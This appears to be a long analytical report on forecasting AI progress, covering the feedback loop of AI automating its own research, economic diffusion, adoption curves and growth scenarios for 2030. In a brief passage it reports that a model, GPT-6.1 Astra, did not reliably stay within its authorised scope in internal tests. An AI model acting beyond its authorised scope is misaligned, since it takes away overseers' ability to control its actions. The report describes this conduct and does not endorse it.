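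The companies made all of these measurements themselves, and both have reasons to want investors to see rapid automation and regulators to see human control. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the company's survey of how staff used its models gave little evidence about the overall level of risk. The reviewers objected to the sample size, the coarse questions and their framing, and noted earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. A weak survey can therefore understate an acceleration as well as exaggerate one, and the reviewers also thought the report had overlooked the possibility of AI speeding up research substantially before automating all of it.

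### Evidence from outside the companies

Researchers outside the laboratories have studied whether AI can do open-ended research with little help. Cunningham and colleagues cite two of these studies. In *Can LLMs generate novel research ideas?* (Si and colleagues, 2025), AI-generated ideas for AI research earned high ratings compared with human ones. *Why LLMs aren't scientists yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts at autonomous research and reports weaknesses in both execution and taste, the judgement of which ideas are worth pursuing.

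Together, the two studies suggest that AI can propose good ideas but can't yet be trusted to choose among them and turn them into sound research on its own. However, four attempts are too few to estimate a success rate, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models since.

METR measured the return to spending more on AI agents that do research, using a competition to train a small language model called NanoGPT as quickly as possible. METR estimated from interviews with contributors that human labour costs about $2,500 for each 1 per cent gain in training speed. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped once spending on a run reached a few thousand dollars. Cunningham and colleagues take this as evidence that running more agents currently does little to strengthen the feedback loop. The result for the agents comes from a single run,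 and a competition that people have worked on for a long time may have few easy gains left.

Interviews are useful mainly for researchers' explanations of why the loop might be strong or weak. The agreed sequence of automation described earlier came from interviews in August and September 2025 with 25 researchers from leading laboratories and universities. Twenty of them named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the laboratory researchers, who see more of the newest systems but also have a stronger motive to believe in them.

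The interviews took place before most of the automation that Anthropic and OpenAI now report, so some participants may have changed their minds. At the time, 17 of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the AI systems best at coding and research for internal use. If they were right, studies that rely on publicly available models will test weaker systems than the ones doing the research, and outsiders will underestimate how strong the feedback is.

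### The dispute over the loop

In a September 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement is starting to happen across the industry and called for government regulation and a broader slowdown, as Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said in May that there was a 60 per cent chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor autonomously by the end of 2028. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks AI will soon be able to improve itself without human intervention, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges 'Extreme Caution' With Pace of AI* (2026).

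Part of the disagreement comes from different uses of the phrase "recursive self-improvement". METR's note on definitions found that some people use it for any feedback from models to their own improvement, while others use it only for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Amodei's statement is plainly true in the weak sense, since Claude already helps to build Claude. Clark's forecast is about autonomy, which doesn't imply the strong sense, because an AI system could build its successor without human help even if each generation took longer to build than the last.

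Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, uses the strong sense and expects the loop to fall short of it. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he predicts several years of rapid gains in which AI becomes central to its own development but friction prevents a takeoff. He thinks AI is good at improving one measure at a time, such as a model's error on a test set, whereas the best researchers make many ideas work together in one system. He estimates that in the later stages of training, the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance accounts for over 90 per cent of the difficulty.

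Lambert also doubts that a laboratory can use thousands of agents well. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents and can sometimes manage 30 or 40, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Copies of the same model also tend to propose similar solutions. Because experiments are expensive, people will keep arguing about who gets the computing power.

AI could learn to manage other agents, and then the supply of human managers would no longer matter. OpenAI's data gives Lambert some support, because high-level planning was still a minimal share of what its agents wrote in August. But that would soon change if planning followed the same path as Claude's share of research. Lambert's point about similar solutions is harder to answer, because more copies of an AI manager would also have the same ideas.

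Lambert expects progress to look "more linear than exponential" in retrospect, but what that implies depends on the measure. Epoch's index rises by a fixed number of points each time training computing power or algorithmic efficiency doubles, so a straight line on the index is already exponential growth in efficiency. If Lambert means linear growth on the index, he agrees with Cunningham and colleagues that the loop is below the threshold. If he means linear growth in efficiency itself, he is predicting a severe slowdown. Ramez Naam, a technology writer who is also sceptical, points to OpenAI's tests on real research tasks, where he sees no clear upward trend in 2026.

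The strongest recent case for an explosion is *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026), published in September by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Pachocki, Clark and 18 co-authors. They argue that full automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the thousands who now work on leading models. According to 董's *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, a Chinese account of the paper, they cite historical data from three areas of AI research in which the return to research was between about 1.2 and 1.9. If returns like these continued after full automation, AI progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

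This finding and the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues mostly describe different moments, so they conflict less than they seem to. After full automation, 1 per cent more efficient algorithms would give a laboratory 1 per cent more AI researchers, so any return above 1 sustains the acceleration. At present, on the generous estimate of 9 per cent a point, the same improvement brings only 0.6 per cent more research effort. The loop's strength today is therefore about 0.7 if the return is 1.2, and about 1.1 if it is 1.9. A strength above 1 would mean that self-sustaining acceleration has already started.

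Both papers could thus be right that the loop is too weak now and would be strong enough after full automation. The main question is whether automation gets that far before returns fall. Hinton and his co-authors acknowledge that hardware limits, tasks that resist automation and diminishing returns could slow or prevent an explosion, though they think preliminary evidence favours a large acceleration. Historical returns also come from a period when computing power was growing rapidly, so they may overstate what AI researchers could achieve with a fixed supply of chips.

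### Data that would narrow the estimate

A laboratory could measure the most uncertain part of the chain with an experiment. It could give a new model to randomly chosen research teams a few weeks before the others, hold every team's computing power fixed, and compare how many improvements each group gets into the next main training run. The new model should be several index points ahead of the one the other teams are still using. With a gap of one point, the laboratory would have to distinguish a 9 per cent gain from a 15 per cent gain, which would take many teams. With a gap of five points, the same rates would give gains of 54 and 101 per cent.

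Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper survey to find out how much computing power limits research. Managers would estimate how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Their answers would be rough, but if they expected almost no gain from doubling the researchers alone, a large AI workforce probably wouldn't add much either.

The laboratories could also publish how much computing power they used to train each model since 2024. Outside researchers could then estimate recent algorithmic progress properly and narrow the range of thresholds in the table, which now runs from 7 to 42 per cent.

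Hinton and his co-authors want governments to place auditors inside companies and make the companies report such figures. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek report on the paper, lists the share of research that AI does, the pace of progress, the division of research spending and the use of AI in high-stakes research decisions. The division of spending would probably improve the estimate more than the share of automated research, which gets most of the attention. No laboratory has published how much of its research budget it spends on running AI systems that do research. A forecaster who knew that share could judge whether it was near the half that the older estimate requires.

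## Estimating how fast AI spreads through the economy

Better AI models change hospitals, banks and factories only when people there use them. Forecasters can estimate the speed of this diffusion separately from the speed of AI research.

Sarma and colleagues separate the first existence of a capability from its deployment, and deployment from the point when society starts to change measurably. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides, has four stages: methods, products, early adoption and adaptation. He warns that evaluating a model doesn't show whether products built on it are useful. The five stages below combine the two schemes, with a measure for each:

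| Stage | Suitable measure | What the measure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| A capability exists | Benchmarks and the developer's internal tests | Whether it works in a real job |
| A company releases it | Date, price and conditions of access | Whether anybody wants it |
| People try it | Surveys of workers and firms | How often they use it, and for what |
| Firms reorganise around it | Share of working hours that involve AI, redesigned jobs | Whether the new arrangement is better |
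| Output changes | Finished products, profits, output per hour | Whether AI was the cause |

Suppose an AI system learns to handle insurance claims. The developer takes six months to release it, insurers' staff take a year to try it, insurers take six years to rebuild their departments around it, and the cost per claim falls two and a half years later. These invented lags add up to ten years. Halving the reorganisation time would save three years, compared with three months for halving the wait for release. Most of the dispute about diffusion concerns how long this reorganisation takes.

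### Electric motors and the case for slow diffusion

The usual precedent is the electrification of American factories, which the economic historian Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. The big gains came after they gave each machine its own motor, because they could then arrange the machines in the order of the work. That often required a new building, and few owners wanted to scrap a factory that still worked. According to Sarma and colleagues, research on electrification finds that productivity gains across manufacturing came two to four decades after the first adoption.

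Official productivity figures can fall while firms reorganise around AI and rise later, a pattern Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the productivity J-curve. Suppose a firm's 100 workers make 100 units a year, and the firm takes ten of them off production to redesign its work around AI. Measured output per worker falls by 10 per cent, because accountants don't record the new methods as something the firm has produced. If the same 100 workers later make 120 units, measured productivity jumps, although part of the gain is a return on the earlier, unrecorded investment. A firm wasting its workers' time on a useless technology would show the same initial dip, so a forecaster can't tell the two cases apart from the dip alone.

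In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) apply this history to AI. They also call electricity and the internet "normal", so the word doesn't imply small effects. They argue that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, and that better models can't remove the limits on how fast that happens. Some of these limits are legal, and others exist because many organisations have to change together. A later guide to the essay, published by AI as Normal Technology, gives the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone can see the drawbacks.

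In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor also revise their earlier view that the common feeling that AI is spreading unusually fast is just a cognitive bias. They now think the feeling has a real cause. People had years to get used to the internet while prices fell, but AI companies give a new capability to everybody at once, so each user has to decide straight away whether to adopt it. They think this has made diffusion only slightly faster. They also acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

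A bigger revision came in June 2026, in AI as Normal Technology's *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*. The essay argues that the barrier to rapid change in software is the work itself, which it divides into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering something that a team can answer for. The original argument might have led a reader to expect rapid change there, because software has few regulatory barriers. Of these three parts, AI has mostly sped up the building. A 2019 paper cited in the essay found that developers spend between 9 and 61 per cent of their time coding, depending on the study. If AI cut that time to zero, a developer would work 1.1 times as fast at the low end and 2.6 times as fast at the high end.

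Narayanan and Kapoor argue that better models won't automate deciding and delivering. Once AI can make a decision well, every competitor can delegate it, so the decisions that give a firm an advantage are the ones people still make. That may describe the past few years well, but it assumes people will stay better than AI at the hardest decisions. Their argument about accountability depends partly on societies choosing to keep humans responsible. They say their view is a prescription as well as a prediction, which makes it harder to score as a forecast.

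In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that a general-purpose technology adds most to a country's power when it spreads through many industries, and that inventing it first matters less. Spreading it takes large numbers of ordinary engineers who can adapt it to local uses. On this view, a country six months behind in AI models could still gain more from AI than the leader. Forecasters who follow Ding need a separate adoption curve for each country, because two countries with the same models could reorganise work around them at very different speeds.

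None of this applies to misuse. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) note that an attacker can cause harm without going through slow organisational adoption. A forecast that AI will take twelve years to spread through the economy is therefore no reason to expect twelve years' warning of AI-assisted cyberattacks.

### Why AI could spread faster than electricity

To electrify, factory owners had to buy motors and put up buildings, but a firm can start using a new AI model over the internet on the day of its release. Sarma and colleagues cite ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users within two months, as a sign that the historical gaps between the stages may not hold for AI. The guide from AI as Normal Technology replies that two months is too short for people to change how they work, and that ChatGPT had apparently reached only 200 million users a year later. Easy copying clearly lets people try a product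 sooner. It could also help firms reorganise faster, for example if one insurer worked out a good way to handle claims and a software company sold the whole process to other insurers.

Competition could have a similar effect, because new firms can change an economy by taking customers from old firms that don't reorganise. Some investors already plan to buy dental practices and accounting firms and rebuild them around AI, though Narayanan and Kapoor think this may be hype. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, an essay on the blog Technologik, acknowledges that AI companies have strong incentives to get their systems adopted, but objects that people cite "competitive pressures" to dismiss court cases, legal compliance, old computer systems and political opposition. Competition is weakest where customers can't easily switch, as with courts, public hospitals and electricity grids.

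Unlike electricity, AI could help to install itself. OpenAI now sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to fit its models into their work. If AI could do those engineers' job, an installation that now takes months might take a week. Sarma and colleagues also raise the possibility that sufficiently capable systems would speed up their own deployment.

ChatGPT provides a small example of a product removing a barrier of this kind. Almost a year after OpenAI released its first reasoning models in ChatGPT, fewer than 1 per cent of users used them on a given day, according to AI as Normal Technology. Users had to choose these models from a menu. Use rose dramatically when GPT-5 began to choose the type of model automatically. A medical regulator's approval is a different sort of barrier. Even if an AI connected itself to every computer in a hospital overnight, the hospital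 could still wait two years for that approval.

Researchers could test these views by timing the same job, such as connecting an AI system to a hospital's appointment records, with each generation of models. The whole process should get much shorter if AI can install itself, whereas on the slow view the technical work should shrink but the total time should barely change. If competition is spreading AI rapidly, firms founded since 2023 should be taking market share from older ones in many industries. If the J-curve is right, the firms that reorganised earliest should be the first to show higher profits. If they are no more profitable than other firms after several years, the dip was probably just a loss.

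### Fitting a curve to American firms

Forecasters often describe adoption with a logistic curve:

dp/dt = r × p × (1 − p)

In the logistic model, p is the share of firms that have adopted AI and r is the rate of spread. Adoption is slow at first because there are few users to learn from, fastest when half the firms have adopted, and slow again when only reluctant firms remain. The odds of adoption, p/(1 − p), grow exponentially at rate r, so two observations of p at different times are enough to estimate r.

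The US Census Bureau asks a large sample of firms about AI every two weeks. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, reports that 18 per cent of firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026. By July 2026 the share was about 22 per cent, according to figures the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis published in August. If November is the starting point, the odds that a firm used AI rose from 0.220 to 0.282 in eight months, a factor of 1.285. The natural logarithm of 1.285 is 0.251, and dividing by two-thirds of a year gives a growth rate of 0.38 a year in the log-odds.

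To go from 10 to 90 per cent adoption, the odds must rise from 1/9 to 9, a factor of 81. The natural logarithm of 81 is 4.39, so if the log-odds rise by 0.38 a year, this takes about 12 years. This is a structural forecast, since the interval is the same whenever adoption reaches 10 per cent.

The estimate is much less precise than the arithmetic suggests:

| Assumption | Rate per year | Years from 10% to 90% |
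|---|---|---|
| 18% rising to 22% | 0.38 | 12 |
| 18.5% rising to 21.5% | 0.28 | 16 |
| 17.5% rising to 22.5% | 0.47 | 9 |
| 18% rising to 22%, but only half of firms ever adopt | 0.50 | 9 (from 5% to 45% of firms) |

The second and third rows show the effect of rounding alone, since a reported 18 per cent could be anything from 17.5 to 18.5. The last row shows that the result also depends on how many firms will eventually adopt, which we can't work out from two early points on a curve. Sampling error adds uncertainty too. Between mid-December and early May, readings ranged from 17 to 20 per cent, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). That 3-point range is nearly as large as the 4-point rise the estimate is based on.

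Earlier data are hard to compare with recent data because the Census Bureau changed its survey question in November 2025. It used to ask whether firms used AI in "producing goods or services" and now asks about "any of its business functions", as the Federal Reserve (2026) explains in a note on AI adoption. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, reports that adoption on the old question rose by 68 per cent in the year to September 2025. Growth that fast implies a logistic rate of at least 0.52 a year, at which adoption would take at most eight and a half years to rise from 10 to 90 per cent. Adoption may have slowed since then, or the two questions may measure things that spread at different speeds. Joining the two series would be worse than using either alone, because the change of wording would look like a burst of adoption.

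The broad wording is a bigger problem than rounding. A firm counts as a user whether one clerk drafts letters with a chatbot or AI agents run most of its operations. The result also depends on whether the survey counts firms or people. The Census figure rises from 18 per cent to 32 per cent when weighted by employment, because large firms are more likely to use AI. In a separate survey of individuals that Allen cites, about 41 per cent reported using generative AI for work in November 2025.

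Serious uses can spread far more slowly than casual ones. AI as Normal Technology cites American Medical Association surveys in which the share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11 per cent in 2023 to 12 per cent in 2024. A logistic curve through those two figures takes about 45 years to go from 10 to 90 per cent. Because the figures are rounded, the time could be as little as 22 years, or the share might not have risen at all. The figures are also too old to reflect today's models, but a forecast for medicine should start from a measure like this one, not the Census share.

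Firms' plans are a check on the fitted curve because past plans have been close to actual adoption. In early 2025, about 9 per cent of firms planned to be using AI by the middle of the year, and the Federal Reserve found that adoption matched that expectation. In the winter of 2025–26, firms expected adoption to reach 22 per cent within six months, which is close to what happened. The fitted curve reaches about 24 per cent in November 2026, but in the Census readings up to May, at most 23 per cent of firms expected to be using AI six months later, so the curve may rise slightly too fast.

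### What adopters get from AI

The estimate of twelve years covers only the stage at which firms try AI. Software is the best place to follow AI from use to output, because each step leaves a record. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. These are the combined effects of three generations of tools, from automatic completion of lines to agents that work alone:

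| Measure | Level after adoption, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 times |

The gains shrink further when the software reaches the public. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in most of the four large app marketplaces they examined, but no increase in total use of new apps during the first three months after launch. Either many of the extra apps are poor or people need longer to find them, and it isn't clear from the data which. The data also exclude software that companies write for themselves, where AI might be more valuable.

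Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and the human effort that follows it. This elasticity measures how easily one input can replace the other, and at zero the two must be combined in fixed proportions. If a stage of work gives equal weight to both inputs (a simplifying assumption made here), doubling the AI's output raises the stage's output by 21 per cent. Multiplying the AI's output by ten raises the stage's output by 26 per cent, and an unlimited supply adds almost nothing more. The limit disappears if AI learns to do the reviewing as well, so 0.25 describes the present division of labour and may not last.

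So far, the newest tools have done little to remove this bottleneck. Automatic completion raised releases by 10 per cent, and agents that work alongside a developer raised them by 20 per cent. If those effects multiply, they account for the whole 30 per cent rise, so agents that work alone seem to have added little. Those agents did raise commits, from 2.4 to 2.8 times the original level. If releases kept rising as models improved, that would be some of the best evidence for fast diffusion, since software has the fewest outside barriers.

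Controlled experiments have become harder to run because workers now depend on AI. In a trial that METR ran in early 2025, 16 experienced developers chose 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided which ones they could do with AI. The developers took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed. *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn’t moved*, a blog post, gives the confidence interval as 2 to 39 per cent. The finding was valid for those developers and tools but is now out of date.

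In a follow-up, METR (2026) estimated that developers from the original group took 18 per cent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Newly recruited developers took 4 per cent less, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had kept some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. If those were the tasks on which AI helps most, the estimates are too low. The refusals are also some evidence of diffusion, since people rarely refuse to work without a tool they use only occasionally.

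### Jobs as a measure of diffusion

Employment figures mostly show slower hiring. AI as Normal Technology cites a study in which Federal Reserve economists found that employment of American software engineers is still growing, but about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. The study can't count engineers who became self-employed. Young workers seem to be affected most. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used American payroll records and found a 13 per cent relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI.

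Layoffs are a poor guide by comparison. New York State asks companies that announce mass layoffs whether AI was a reason. By late May 2026 only one had said yes, and it accounted for 46 of about 25,000 workers. Companies may have reasons not to report AI as a cause, but many also exaggerate its role when they talk to investors. In a survey of more than 1,000 executives that the same essay cites, 21 per cent had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI, and only 2 per cent had made them because of AI they had put to use.

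The survey also implies that the stages don't always happen in order. A firm that cuts staff because it expects AI to replace them reduces employment before it has reorganised anything. If the AI then disappoints, the firm may have to hire again. A forecaster who took falling employment as proof that diffusion was complete would date the last stage years too early.

### Models that developers hold back

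A company may restrict or withhold a capability it has created, although most models of diffusion assume it will sell the capability soon afterwards. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, two days after classing it as the company's first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI said it would limit the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Later that month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

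Restrictions like these make a single release date misleading. Customers got Astra's programming ability in September, but most still have no access to its strongest cyber abilities. A survey that found many firms using Astra would not measure how far those cyber abilities had spread.

A delay matters less when the later stages take longer. In the insurance example, holding the model back for another six months would lengthen a ten-year process by 5 per cent. If AI could install itself and the whole process took 18 months, the same delay would lengthen it by a third. Withholding a model would therefore do little to slow AI's spread if diffusion is as slow as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, but much more if diffusion is fast.

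A developer can also use a model internally without selling it, and most of the researchers interviewed in 2025 expected this to happen. AI research may then speed up while the rest of the economy works with older systems, and adoption surveys won't measure the speedup.

Competitors limit how long one company's restraint can slow diffusion. Kapoor and Narayanan think adversaries, especially states, can match the leading models within months, and that restrictions deprive the public of beneficial uses in the meantime. But a rival that reaches the same capability may find the same safety problems and hold its own model back. To estimate how long restraint delays diffusion, a forecaster needs three dates for each capability: when it first appeared in internal tests, when selected users got it, and when anyone could buy it. Companies usually publish the last two, but the internal date often becomes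 public only after an incident or a leak.

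## Combining capability, feedback and diffusion in one model

The simplest way to combine estimates of capability and diffusion is to multiply them. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, multiply the share of the economy's tasks that AI can affect by the share of that work that people actually do with it. They wrote the paper for Anthropic's research institute, and they estimate these shares at 14 and 10 per cent in mid-2026, so AI was doing about 1.4 per cent of all work. For 2030 they consider values from 20 to 50 per cent for capability and from 20 to 60 per cent for diffusion. The highest and lowest values give four combinations:

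| Capability and diffusion | Share of work AI does in 2030 | What an outside observer would see |
|---|---|---|
| Slow capability, slow diffusion | 20% × 20% = 4% | Models improve a little each year, adoption surveys creep up, and growth and unemployment stay near normal |
| Slow capability, fast diffusion | 20% × 60% = 12% | Benchmark scores hardly move, but familiar tools spread to most offices and productivity rises |
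| Fast capability, slow diffusion | 50% × 20% = 10% | Models pass one test after another and AI companies reorganise their own work, while most other firms carry on much as before |
| Fast capability, fast diffusion | 50% × 60% = 30% | Test scores, adoption, output and job losses all rise within a few years |

A forecaster who expects a strong feedback loop in AI research should give more weight to the two rows with fast capability.

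In the middle two rows, AI does about the same amount of work, so economic statistics would look similar, but the amount of work it could still take on differs. With fast capability and slow diffusion, AI could do another 40 per cent of the economy's work as soon as people adopted it. With slow capability and fast diffusion, it could do only another 8 per cent, and growth would soon fade unless the models improved.

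Observers could most easily misread the transition if AI capability rose quickly while the economy barely changed. Suppose capability reaches 50 per cent by 2030 but diffusion stays at its 2026 level of 10 per cent. AI then does 5 per cent of all work, barely more than the 4 per cent in the slowest case, and observers could not distinguish the two cases from output or employment figures. Korinek and colleagues see the same ambiguity in today's data. AI has had little effect on the labour market so far, which could mean its effects will stay small or a much larger change is only beginning.

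Other evidence could show whether capability is far ahead of diffusion or is itself advancing slowly. If it is far ahead, the few firms that have rebuilt their work around the newest models should be pulling well ahead of their competitors, and the price of a fixed piece of work, such as checking a contract, should be falling quickly. AI companies should also be handing more of their own research to AI. If capability is advancing slowly, the keenest adopters will do only slightly better than everyone else. Benchmarks also help, unless AI companies keep their best models to themselves.

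Investment is a poor guide, because building a data centre adds to GDP before the data centre does any useful work. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* links to a report that AI-related capital spending contributed 1.39 percentage points to American growth in the year to September 2026. That figure includes spending on data centres whether or not they are ever used.

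### How hard-to-automate tasks limit growth

Output depends on both the share of work AI does and how well cheap tasks can make up for expensive ones. Economists measure the second with the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs producers use when the inputs' relative price changes by 1 per cent. When the elasticity is below one, producers use more of whatever gets cheaper but spend a smaller share of their budget on it, and the tasks that have not become cheaper increasingly limit output.

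Suppose AI makes half of all tasks A times as productive and leaves the other half as they were. If the two halves had equal weight to begin with, output rises to this multiple of its old level, where σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution:

Y = [½ × A^((σ−1)/σ) + ½]^(σ/(σ−1))

At σ = 0.5 the formula simplifies to 1/(½/A + ½). A tenfold gain then gives 1/0.55, or about 1.8 times the old output. Even if A becomes infinite, output only doubles. At σ = 1 the formula becomes the square root of A, so a tenfold gain gives 3.2 times the old output and there is no ceiling. The results for other values vary widely:

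| Elasticity of substitution | Output after a tenfold gain on half of tasks | Output after an unlimited gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.19 times | 1.19 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 0.61 | 2.1 times | 3.0 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | No limit |

The lowest row of growth matches an illustration by the economist Charles Jones. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Jones calculated that replacing all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, would raise GDP by 19 per cent.

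The formula assumes that workers don't move between the two halves of the economy. If everyone whose task AI takes over could move to the other half, the bottleneck would have twice as many workers, and at σ = 0.5 the ceiling would rise from 2 to 4. Retraining and job searches therefore affect how much an economy gains from AI, as well as who benefits.

The ceiling also rises as AI becomes able to improve more tasks. With σ = 0.5 and no movement of workers, it is one divided by the share of tasks that AI can't improve, so it is 10 if that share is a tenth and 100 if it is a hundredth. Much of the dispute about explosive growth is therefore about the last few tasks. Growth can also be fast before output reaches the ceiling. An economy that doubled in five years and then stopped growing would have grown by 15 per cent a year during those five years.

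Nobody knows the right elasticity for AI. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5, which traces back to an estimate for three broad groups of occupations, and they note that other estimates range from below one to above it. Jones and Christopher Tonetti assume a lower value in a paper on how "weak links" restrain growth. The essay *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* objects that nothing in their model is specific to AI, and that a growth economist would have recognised all its parts ten years ago. It accepts the paper as an account of past automation but doubts that it will persuade people who expect AI to be different. Past machines always left some tasks to people, and if AI and robots eventually leave none, the estimated elasticity will have little bearing on the outcome.

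### Four models side by side

Four models combine these parts in different ways. Davidson's 2023 model was the first to connect computing power, research and the wider economy in enough detail for others to test their own assumptions. It is now mainly of historical interest because its inputs predate most of today's systems. Epoch AI built GATE in 2025. The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's organisation, released the AI Futures Model in December 2025 and has since updated its forecasts.

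| Model | Main inputs | Mechanism | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's model | Computing power needed to automate the first 20 per cent of tasks and then all of them; returns to research | AI does more of the work, including research, which attracts investment and improves chips and algorithms | Dates, and the length of the takeoff |
| GATE | Computing power needed for automation; elasticity of substitution; costs of investment | Automation raises output, and investors put some of it into more chips and research | Investment, automation and economic growth |
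| AI Futures Model | Trend in METR's time horizons; growth in computing power; AI's judgement about research | AI automates programming, then the choice of experiments, and so speeds up its own development | Dates from a fully automated coder to superintelligence |
| Korinek and colleagues | Capability, diffusion, gain per use, and how far AI replaces workers | AI makes tasks cheaper and displaces workers, who have to look for other jobs | Growth, wages, labour share and unemployment |

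The AI Futures Model treats feedback in detail but leaves out the spread of AI through the economy. Korinek and colleagues include that spread but little feedback, and they set the paths of both capability and diffusion by assumption. Research speeds up slightly in their model because AI raises GDP and research gets the same share of GDP as it would have without AI. Even in the most extreme case, this raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6 per cent by 2030, and better ideas don't lead to further automation. Any effect of AI improving itself has to enter through the assumed gain per use, so the small research effect is not evidence that the feedback loop is weak.

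GATE connects automation to growth most directly. In Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth can exceed 20 per cent a year when AI has automated only 30 per cent of tasks, although growth above 30 per cent requires automating about 50 to 70 per cent. Epoch's researchers were surprised that such fast growth came so early. GATE's default setting is equivalent to an elasticity of substitution of about 0.61, so the model does not assume that tasks easily replace each other.

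In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI also does 30 per cent of the economy's work, and growth reaches 15.4 per cent. The two models are therefore closer than their reputations suggest. But 30 per cent automation would not necessarily bring rapid growth. If automation took forty years to reach that level, its effect in any single year would be small.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) had already separated this effect, a sharp but one-time rise in output from automating many tasks within a brief period, from two others that could last longer. The first is that an AI workforce can expand much faster than a human one. The second is that doubling the economy's inputs might more than double its output, because a richer economy can build more AI workers, who make it richer still. They reviewed nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and concluded that none decisively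 rules out growth about ten times as fast as today's, which is a weaker claim than saying such growth is likely.

### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their three scenarios for the American economy. All three begin from the same estimates for mid-2026 and differ in what happens afterwards:

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions for 2030** | | | |
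| Share of tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where people use AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **Results at the start of 2030** | | | |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
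| Labour's share of income (60% now) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

Much of the extreme result comes from how fast AI takes on work. In Korinek and colleagues' curves, AI's share of all work rises from about 17 per cent at the start of 2029 to 30 per cent a year later. If it then stayed at 30 per cent, most of the extra growth would disappear, though the economy would remain much larger. Almost all the divergence between the scenarios comes after 2027. In Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), Korinek says it will become clear over the next year or two how fast capability, diffusion and productivity are rising, but Axios reports that unrelated economic shocks could hide the early signs.

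The labour share falls because workers no longer earn wages for automated tasks. In the extreme scenario, total labour income is almost exactly what it would have been without AI, while income from capital is 81 per cent higher. Wages in cognitive occupations, which include management, professional, sales and office work, are 11.5 per cent lower than they would have been without AI. Wages in all other occupations are 34 per cent higher, because labour there has become relatively scarce. In principle, a transfer worth about 9 per cent of GDP could fully compensate cognitive workers. Korinek and colleagues point out that no country has ever made transfers on that scale in response to a new technology.

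Forecasts of unemployment depend as much on assumptions about how workers and wages adjust as on assumptions about AI. In the extreme scenario, displaced cognitive workers are less than a quarter as effective at finding work in other occupations as past data suggest. Cognitive wages also adjust slowly, taking a year to close half the gap to the level that would employ everyone. If wages adjusted at once, under the same assumptions about AI, cognitive unemployment would be 2.6 per cent instead of 17.9, but cognitive wages would be 42 per cent lower than without AI.

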